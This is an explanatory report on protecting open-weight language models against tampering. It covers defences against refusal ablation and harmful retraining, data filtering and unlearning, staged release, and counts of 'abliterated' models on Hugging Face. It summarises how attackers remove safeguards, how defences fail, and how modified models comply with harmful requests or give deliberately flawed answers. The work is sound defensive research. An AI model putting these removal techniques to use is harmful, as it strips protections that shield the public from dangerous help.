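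The team retrained Qwen2.5 7B several times, leaving out one term each time. The full method had a composite score of 0.878. Dropping the refusal term lowered it to 0.798, dropping the forced openings to 0.774 and dropping separability to 0.705. Dropping the compliance term lowered it to 0.486, because the model often refused harmless requests or wrote incoherent replies. That model still had lower harm scores than the one trained with the full method.

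In Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP stopped the refusal direction from separating harmful requests from harmless ones, as intended. Before training, a random harmful request lay further along that direction than a random harmless one 99.7 per cent of the time. After training, it did so 48.8 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The model had not lost the distinction, since another direction still separated the two groups 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing that other direction did not help an attacker much either, giving a harm score of 0.036 with INSEP, compared with 0.395 without INSEP.

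Across the eight models, INSEP's mean composite score was 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next-best defence and 0.469 for no defence. It scored highest on every model, though on Mistral 7B it narrowly beat ART, by 0.629 to 0.614. The clearest drawback was that Phi-4's over-refusal rate rose from about 10 to 22 per cent.

These results still come from INSEP's inventors, and they don't cover attackers who optimise a new direction against the protected model. Training INSEP on five token positions instead of one partly protects against a simpler attack, which searches over other tokens in the prompt. This cut the worst harm score in Llama 3.2 1B from 0.328 to 0.133 without lowering the composite, but took 500 training steps instead of 150. Brugere and colleagues also expect attackers to develop weight edits that estimate refusal in a non-linear way, which INSEP was not built to resist.

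The benchmark also does not cover further training. The team checked this only once, on Llama 3.2 1B, and the other defences did no better than INSEP. All seven finished within 0.07 of the undefended model's harm score, and four finished above it.

### Defences designed for other attacks

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, diverts the activations that lead to harmful content, so that the model can't complete a harmful answer. In principle, this could still work after a user has removed refusal. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, rerouting cut the success rate of standard ablation to 1.1 per cent. But the rate was 65.0 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, almost the same as without the defence, and 77.6 per cent in Qwen3 8B. In Yi 1.5 9B, the defence stopped ablation completely, but it made the untampered model comply with more harmful requests, 50.3 per cent instead of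 27.0 per cent.

Representation rerouting came second to INSEP in Brugere and colleagues' comparison, but it had almost no effect on two Qwen models. A search for better settings raised its composite score on one of these, Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.459 to 0.763. With those settings, standard ablation still produced a harm score of 0.824.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses a more flexible simulated attacker than ReFAT. During training, software searches for limited changes to the activations that would make the model comply, and the model learns to refuse despite them. Muhamed and colleagues found that LAT cut the success rate of standard ablation in Llama 3 8B to 6.8 per cent. However, the automated search still succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time, and the protected model answered only 20.8 per cent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

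Other defences are meant to withstand harmful retraining. TAR simulates a short run of it, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the starting weights so that the model still refuses after the simulated run. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original. SEAM is designed to arrange the weights so that each training step towards harmful answers also makes the model's useful answers worse.

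These defences assume that a user has to train a model to get harmful answers from it. The attacks that Kuo and colleagues published in May 2026 exploit this assumption and need no retraining. A model learns a lot of dangerous material in its main training, so the user may only need to remove refusal. On three sets of harmful requests, ablation of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85, 97 and 97 per cent of the time with no defence, and 73, 96 and 93 per cent with SEAM.

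TAR seemed to do better, but the size of the benefit is unclear. For one set of requests, Kuo and colleagues report an attack success rate of 33 per cent in one table and 77 per cent in another, apparently for the same attack. For a different set, two experiments gave rates of 26 and 83 per cent. TAR also made the model less useful, as earlier tests had found. The model scored 47.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 68.0 per cent without the defence.

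The scoring somewhat favoured the attacker. Kuo and colleagues edited each 8-billion-weight model in up to 96 ways and counted a request as answered if any edited version answered it. Someone publishing a single edited model has to choose one version. When the team chose one using a separate sample of requests, the success rates against SEAM were 58, 84 and 8 per cent. With five versions, they were 69, 95 and 90 per cent, so a user would not need many copies to get most of the benefit of using them all.

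Conversely, defences against ablation can fail to stop harmful retraining. With ART alone, retraining succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, the same as with no defence. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rate from 76.6 to 43 per cent for retraining and from 99 to 67 per cent for ablation. This was the best result against both kinds of tampering, but a user would still succeed often. Hossain and colleagues independently tested how well ReFAT, representation rerouting and LAT resist retraining, using versions of Llama 3 8B released by each method's inventors. They found that none of the three gave much protection.

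### Comparing the costs

Muhamed and colleagues ran the same tests on several defences for Llama 3 8B. The table of their results includes RepBend, which, like representation rerouting, changes how a model represents harmful content. All figures are percentages except the training times.

| Defence | Standard ablation succeeds | Automated search succeeds | Harmless requests answered | Time for one training run |
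|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 94.8 | None |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 91.6 | 2 minutes |
| Representation rerouting | 1.1 | 24.0 | 95.6 | 1 hour |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 98.4 | 5 hours |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60.4 | 8 hours |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 | 20.8 | 15 hours |

ReFAT and LAT give hardly any protection against the automated search, which represents a more persistent attacker, even though they cause the most over-refusal. A developer who tried only standard ablation would miss this and conclude that all five defences work. RepBend looks best in this comparison, but standard ablation still succeeded against it 81.0 per cent of the time in Mistral 7B. The differences between defences also narrowed when the refusal direction was estimated repeatedly, with the highest attack success rates at 58 per cent for RepBend, 60 for ReFAT, 65 for DDO and 75 for representation rerouting.

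Training time is probably the least important drawback for a developer, since even 15 hours on one graphics processor is very little compared with training the original model. It matters more to a company that hosts thousands of modified models and wants to protect each one, a use Muhamed and colleagues propose for DDO. But if the original model is public, a user can still download and edit that. The two-minute figure excludes the search for good settings, which took about ten minutes for each of seven additional models.

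Brugere and colleagues' results cover more models and show how often each defence is worse than none.

| Defence | Mean harm | Mean composite | Mean composite against the most harmful attack | Models scoring below no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 of 8 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 of 8 |
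| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |

(The last column uses the composite with mean harm. AMRA does not work on Phi-4's architecture.)

INSEP and DDO look like the most promising defences against ablation, but neither team tested the other's. A direct comparison by outside researchers, with attackers who know how each defence works, would be much more useful than another test by either team. None of these defences is a good option for a developer worried about retraining.

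### When one edited copy is enough

Muhamed and colleagues describe DDO as a way to make the easiest attacks harder, and Brugere and colleagues are similarly cautious about INSEP. But a defence has to stop everyone who tries to remove refusal, because anyone who succeeds can share the edited model.

Suppose 100 people independently try to remove a model's refusals, and each has a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

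1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994, or 99.4 per cent.

If a better defence cuts each person's chance of removing refusal to 0.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 people succeeds falls to about 39 per cent. If the model is popular enough to attract 1,000 attempts, that chance goes back up to more than 99 per cent. A defence that only makes refusal harder to remove is therefore most useful for models that few people want to tamper with. Russinovich reports that edited copies of essentially every popular model appear within days of its release.

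For popular models, the main benefit of these defences is probably delay. A defence might stop people who rely on existing tools until someone updates the tools, but the update could then work on every model with the same defence. The delay is still useful if it gives others time to prepare for what the model can do, for example by fixing software flaws that it could help attackers find.

Russinovich proposes a defence that would affect shared copies too. Fool's Gold assumes that a user will succeed in removing refusal, and trains the model to then give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests. Training simulates ablation and rewards answers in which one critical detail, such as a quantity or temperature, is false. Separate terms in the training objective keep the unedited model refusing hazardous requests and otherwise behaving normally.

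An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that training can tie a behaviour to ablation in this way. Qwen3 14B learned to produce the phrase while the software simulated ablation. It then used the phrase in 0.55 per cent of replies before real ablation and 99.98 per cent afterwards. With ordinary training, it used the phrase in 78.31 per cent of replies before ablation and 0.14 per cent afterwards.

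Seven of the eight models that Russinovich tested met the targets set in advance. After ablation, between 51 and 90 per cent of their answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for ablated models without the defence. Anyone who downloads an edited copy gets both true and false answers, with nothing marking which are false. But a user can ask the same question many times and compare the replies. Combining 64 answers from Qwen3 14B produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of the requests, and the rate was considerably higher for some other models.

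False answers also carry risks, since a wrong chemical procedure can still injure people. Russinovich says safe use would need closer supervision of the false content than the experiments provided. Safety researchers who remove refusal to find out what a model knows could underestimate its knowledge unless the developer tells them about the defence. The correct information remains in the weights, and the tests did not cover users who retrain the model on correct answers from elsewhere.

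## Leaving dangerous capability out of the model

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Users can still remove the model's refusals, but doing so doesn't add the missing knowledge, so they have to train the model on the subject before it can give useful answers.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all of the text, and the others from filtered versions.

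The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which the team made by having Llama 3.3 70B pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92 per cent of the main training documents passed this stage and needed no further checks. In the second stage, a small language model estimates how likely each remaining document is to be unsafe, and the filter discards those that score above a threshold. The team trained this model on about 198,000 examples to tell sensitive documents from ordinary biology.

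Filtering takes little computing compared with training. The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. Removing only the harmful documents is harder, and both of the team's versions also discarded many harmless ones. The stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist flagged, which was about 8 per cent of documents in the main training and 9 per cent in a final phase that concentrates on high-quality text. The other version used the classifier in the final phase only, which cut the share removed there to 5 per cent.

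The team tested the models on weapons-related biology using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on the original set, so the team made two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and the other scores each answer separately so that the model can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. The team saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

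The team then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them on the 24,453 sensitive documents. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose only protection was added after the main training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which can undo protections by accident, left the filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions unchanged. The same training quickly undid representation rerouting, one of the defences in the previous section.

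Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data. The data could cost far more. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their documents and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. The latter estimate is quite uncertain because nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

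The models also give some reason for caution because they were less capable than other open models of their size, and the team didn't train them to hold conversations. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter. They add that developers often do not publish how much data they removed.

### When the missing data is public

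Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a setting where an attacker can easily obtain the filtered-out data. They studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Developers usually release biological models with open weights, and some already leave out viral data as a precaution. The team trained models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

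Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size. But training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. The sequences are mostly public, so finding them would add little to the cost.

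The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But the team measured how well the models predict proteins, and there is no established way to convert those scores into a risk of harm. The results also differed widely between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about three quarters of the measured loss of ability to predict sequences. A developer who reported only the average could give the impression that the filter worked equally well for every family.

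### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced the models' ability in biology, a neighbouring subject, less than removing documents did.

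With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it, by training their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but the type of filter matters.

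Filtering training data seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suggest that this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or compliance with a harmful request need not depend on any particular facts.

### Dangerous information from documents and searches

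Filtering does not stop a model from using information in a text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about sensitive biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well, even though filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject.

Representation rerouting did prevent the models from using the abstracts, so the team combined it with filtering. The combination also resisted some other attacks better. But no defence worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

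How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a person can find a document by searching, the model may be little more than a convenience. A model that knows the subject might still be better at choosing sources and combining them, just as experts search more effectively than beginners. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. The experiment would be useful because people increasingly run models with search tools, and a developer can't switch those tools off once the weights are public.

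### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied data removal to a much larger model in October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed during this further training that the model was steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both before the open release. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company kept the general coding material.

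Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to write a working exploit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0 |
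| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5 |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the improvement over Kimi K3 would have been 57.2 points without them, and they prevented only

9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 0.17,

or about a sixth of it. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

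One plausible explanation is that hacking depends less on specialised facts than sensitive biology does. Someone who exploits a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and notice where it goes wrong. A model uses the same skills whenever it fixes an ordinary bug. If most hacking skill comes from general coding ability, a developer can't remove it without making the model worse at coding, including at finding flaws to repair.

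The comparison doesn't prove this, because Moonshot started from a model that had already finished its original training. Kimi K3 may have learned a lot about security during that training, and removing material later could not erase that knowledge. A better test would filter out security material from the start of training, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, and measure both hacking and ordinary coding. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security skills as an open question.

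Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is more modest than making the model incapable of hacking. It said that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help more organisations check their own software, especially older systems that rarely get a security review.

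This standard allows open models to become more dangerous whenever closed ones do. It also treats access to the two kinds of model as equivalent, although a closed model's provider can block requests and suspend accounts. Even so, Moonshot published a direct comparison of the model with and without the removals, and other developers could usefully do the same.

### Why unlearning is easier to reverse

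Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge afterwards, by training the finished model to do badly on a subject and keep its other abilities. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on texts about that subject towards a random vector while keeping its activations on other texts close to their original values.

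Further training can make a model appear ignorant without removing much of what it learned. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work in which such training usually added only a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities. Removing that wrapper is much less work for a user than teaching a model facts it has never seen.

Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. After unlearning, their model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But when they trained it on medical papers, it improved almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. In models with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering withstood about 1.5 times as much retraining as unlearning did, and token removal about 13 times as much. Document filtering's advantage was much smaller than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The two teams used different subjects, models and filters,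 so it is hard to say why.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with something like unlearning during the main training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which make text easier for the model to predict, they took one reversed step on some of the filtered-out medical documents to make them harder to predict. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's level. These are the results for models with about 1 billion weights.

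| Method | Medical tokens needed (millions) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with reversed steps | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The reversed steps had little effect on general text, but answers to biology questions were slightly worse than with document filtering alone. The advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model (113 million weights) to 20-fold in the largest.

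In absolute terms, the protection is still small. The largest model learned from about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20.6 billion in total, so reversing the protection took

2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001,

or 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training. And when Glarou and Jaggi kept retraining past that point, the model's performance on medical questions converged with that of the token-filtered model.

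O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false information about biological threats into the final phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Releasing a model in stages

A determined user may be able to restore missing knowledge, so a developer may also want to control who gets the weights and when. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, or to a small group, and publishes the weights later. This gives outsiders time to test the model while the developer can still change it or withhold the weights.

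Kimi K3 is a recent example. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, describes tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The model was less capable of attacking a simulated company network than the leading American models, but NIST reported that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported. The staged release gave the public an early warning, but nothing obliged Moonshot to act on it. K3.1 Pro's hosted stage lasted less than two weeks, which is little time for outside testers to examine such a large model.

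*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making each increase in openness depend on evidence that the developer can manage the risks. It notes that developers have no common standard for this, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Staged release gives up the least openness of the options here because the public eventually gets everything, but the developer's control ends at that point.

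### Withholding the strongest version

A developer can also publish a weaker model and keep a stronger one private. Moonshot did this in a limited way, since it did not release the version that scored 90.5 per cent. Maiwald and colleagues describe a more deliberate method, which confines a dangerous ability to a small set of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights from the public copy and offer the complete model to trusted users.

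O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement for hosted models, in which the provider filters the training data and then lets trusted users connect the model to a database on the missing subject. The model's ability to use documents is a weakness when the weights are public, but it is useful here because the provider decides who can reach the database.

Both arrangements preserve legitimate uses, such as vaccine research, but only for people the provider approves. Independent researchers can't download, examine or adapt the full model. The benefit to public safety shrinks once another developer publishes an equally capable model.

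### Locking the weights

If a developer could make weights resist further training, it could publish them with less risk that users would add dangerous skills. The reversed training steps and defences such as TAR are attempts at this. The evidence so far suggests that these methods can slow retraining, but not that they can prevent it. Casper and colleagues state that enough training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

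Locking also restricts legitimate users. A hospital adapting Glarou and Jaggi's model to medicine would face the same extra work as an attacker. A lock on one narrow subject may be an acceptable compromise, but a lock on all further training would remove one of the main reasons to download a model.

### Running a model without exposing its weights

The remaining options let people use a model, or part of one, on their own machines while keeping some or all of the weights secret. Casper and colleagues discuss three such designs. None is open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently.

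Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure machines, which check that they have permission to run it. Users would need specialised equipment, and smaller developers might not be able to afford the infrastructure. Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful only in niche applications, if at all.

If users compute directly on encrypted weights, only the developer can encrypt each input, so users still depend on its servers. Current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Even the Deep Ignorance models, which are small by today's standards, are roughly a hundred times larger.

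Splitting the model is closer to being practical. The user's machine runs some layers and the developer's server runs the others, so the user can examine part of the model but can't run all of it alone. The two machines have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down. An attacker might also reconstruct the server's layers from their inputs and outputs. This is easy when the server holds only a small part of the model, but researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to make it difficult.

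## Tracking modified models after release

A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer, so the developer can learn about modified copies mostly from the people who make and upload them. Many use Hugging Face, the main public host for open-weight models. Each upload there has its own page, called a repository, with the model's files and the uploader's description and tags.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
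|---|---|---|
| Names, tags and descriptions | What the uploader says about the model | Modified models without a label |
| Lineage | Which models and training data a copy came from | Anything the uploader leaves out |
| Download counts | How often people fetch the files | Who they are and what they do with them |
| Tests of a sample | How particular copies reply | Every copy outside the sample |

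This evidence is mostly public, so a regulator can gather it as easily as the developer can. It doesn't cover private use, and someone who edits a model and never uploads it leaves no public trace. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explained in May 2026 that private use doesn't need an internet connection.

### How many modified models there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions that suggested someone had weakened a model's safeguards. The search terms ranged from "uncensored" to "roleplay". After dropping models that don't generate text, Sokhansanj was left with 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

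Such a search depends on what uploaders write. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used lineage in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime. They built a network of 17,104 models and the datasets behind them, linking each model to those it was made from by training, merging, compression or copying. Their software then spread labels along these links, starting from 1,218 models already labelled as uncensored. One model's description, for example, gave no details of its safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful text.

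This method identified 11,598 uncensored models. The team checked 84 of them at random, and all 84 were uncensored. That is a good result, but the true error rate could still be about 3.5 per cent, since

(1 − 0.035)⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05,

which means that a clean sample would turn up one time in 20 even at that rate. An error rate of 3.5 per cent would amount to about 400 models. The check also can't show how many uncensored models the software missed.

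Two counts from 2026 are smaller. Michigan Public reported more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported more than 6,500 under three tags in July.

| Source | Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | 2024 | About 600 | Abliterated models |
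| Lin and colleagues | August 2025 (published) | 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, found through lineage |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching a wide set of search terms |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of a removal tool |

The lower figures for 2026 don't mean that modified models became rarer. Sokhansanj's search included role-play models, some of which may have their safeguards intact. Lin and colleagues included base models that nobody had trained to refuse. The most popular model in their count, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from a well-known developer, so it is not an example of tampering.

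Only the two figures from Michigan Public are roughly comparable, and they suggest a tenfold increase in about two years. Part of that increase could come from a change in labelling, because the word "abliterated" was new in 2024. The difference between 6,000 in May and 6,500 in July is weak evidence of growth, since the later count used more tags.

One model can also have several repositories. Someone who edits a model and uploads it at full size and in three compressed sizes may create four. One account in Sokhansanj's data had 1,593 repositories, 18.5 per cent of the total, apparently because its owner converts and uploads models systematically.

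Each of these counts is a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face, which hosted over 2 million when Sokhansanj collected the data. The 8,608 repositories were about 0.4 per cent of that total.

### What downloads show

Sokhansanj's repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, excluding 837 repositories for which no figure was available. A single unmodified model, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, had 38.4 million.

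Five accounts supplied 60.6 per cent of the downloads, ten supplied 76.8 per cent and twenty supplied 85.8 per cent. (The paper's abstract mistakenly attributes the first figure to the top 5 per cent of accounts, but that would be about 65 accounts, which can't have a smaller share than the top twenty.) A host could cover most downloads by watching twenty accounts, although those accounts had 4,647 repositories between them. If the host started removing their models, the owners could open new accounts, and the downloads might become much harder to follow.

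Download counts do not measure how many people use a model. A company that starts a fresh cloud machine every day may download the same model 365 times a year, while a service that downloads it once may offer it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face does not publish figures per user, and its counts leave out copies people get from other hosts or from each other.

Trends in uploads can be hard to interpret too. Qwen models made up 16.6 per cent of the modified models from before March 2025 and 32.1 per cent of later ones, while the share of Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. But people may also have had less interest in modifying Phi, and a developer can't tell which explanation is right from upload counts alone.

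### Whether modified models answer

A label such as "uncensored" is only the uploader's claim, so someone has to test the model. Testing all of them would take a long time. Lin and colleagues put the time to install one model at ten minutes or more, and Hugging Face had 700,000 language models in June 2024. One machine working without a break would need

700,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 13 years.

Sokhansanj therefore tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. The requests were mostly direct, without tricks to get round a refusal. GPT-5 judged the replies, and agreed with a human reader on whether the model had complied in 99.7 per cent of 300 cases. (Llama 3.3 70B agreed in only 68.3 per cent.)

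The details of the test can't fully explain the gap, but 80 per cent is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj took one model from each family and favoured large and recent ones. The five unmodified models can't include the originals of all 20 modified ones, so some of the gap may come from differences between families. Some requests concerned bias, misinformation or rules specific to the European Union or China, and answering those is not always dangerous.

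### How much help they give an attacker

Compliance alone doesn't make a model useful to an attacker. The answer also has to be right, and to offer something the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere. As a rough guide,

share of requests that get real help = share answered × share of answers that help.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small modified model answers every request, but only 1 per cent of its answers help. A much more capable model with its safeguards in place answers 20 per cent of requests, and 12 per cent of its answers help. The small model therefore helps with 1 per cent of requests and the capable model with 2.4 per cent, so the small model is less dangerous. If someone removes the capable model's refusals, it helps with 12 per cent of requests. A regulator with limited time would do better to watch for modified copies of the most capable models than to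 count every copy.

In August 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, published a pilot benchmark that covered both factors. It graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the replies gave help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Only two of the models had had their safeguards deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. The unmodified models were often unreliable too. Across the benchmark, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the user gave a research purpose for the same request instead of a harmful one.

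The most detailed evidence on a single model concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Stokel-Walker, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. Arditi and colleagues' estimate for a 70-billion-weight model is far lower, at under five dollars, but a criminal group could easily afford either.

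Those results concern willingness. To measure ability, Anthropic had the model try to write complete exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test, of 100 tasks in other software, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent, Mythos Preview 6 per cent, and GLM-5.3's predecessor zero.

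Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) argues that competition in the domestic AI race drives the alarm over open models at least as much as safety does. But others have also found GLM-5.3 capable. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had found the gap between open and closed models narrowing before GLM-5.3. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two earlier open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

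A model can succeed in tests without being used in a successful attack. On 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran in private.

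There is better evidence that people build uncensored models into products. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications from seven directories of AI tools and found that 52 used uncensored models. They also found 229 open-source applications that used such models and 32 listings on three underground forums. Erotic role-play and uncensored chat were common uses. Some applications also offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse. The study shows that criminals want these models and share advice on building them, but it does not measure how many crimes the models made possible.

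### The case for modified models

People who make or use modified models give several reasons for doing so. A security tester may need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious, and a model that refuses to write one is little use. Michigan Public quotes the head of an AI security company, who says that such models can help catch criminals, and a terrorism researcher, who says that police could use them to simulate attacks. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people defend their systems. Safety researchers can remove refusals to find out what a model knows.

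Others object to the restrictions themselves. The developer of a popular tool for removing safety training calls that training "censorship" and told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. In this view, a model is a tool for finding and processing information, like a search engine, and criminals will use it as they use other tools. The developer also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

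The main counter-argument in Stokel-Walker's article comes from Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, who says that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but a public host makes the modified models available to everyone else too. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article, reports that Woodward nevertheless accepts that unrestricted models are useful for investigating flaws, and that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

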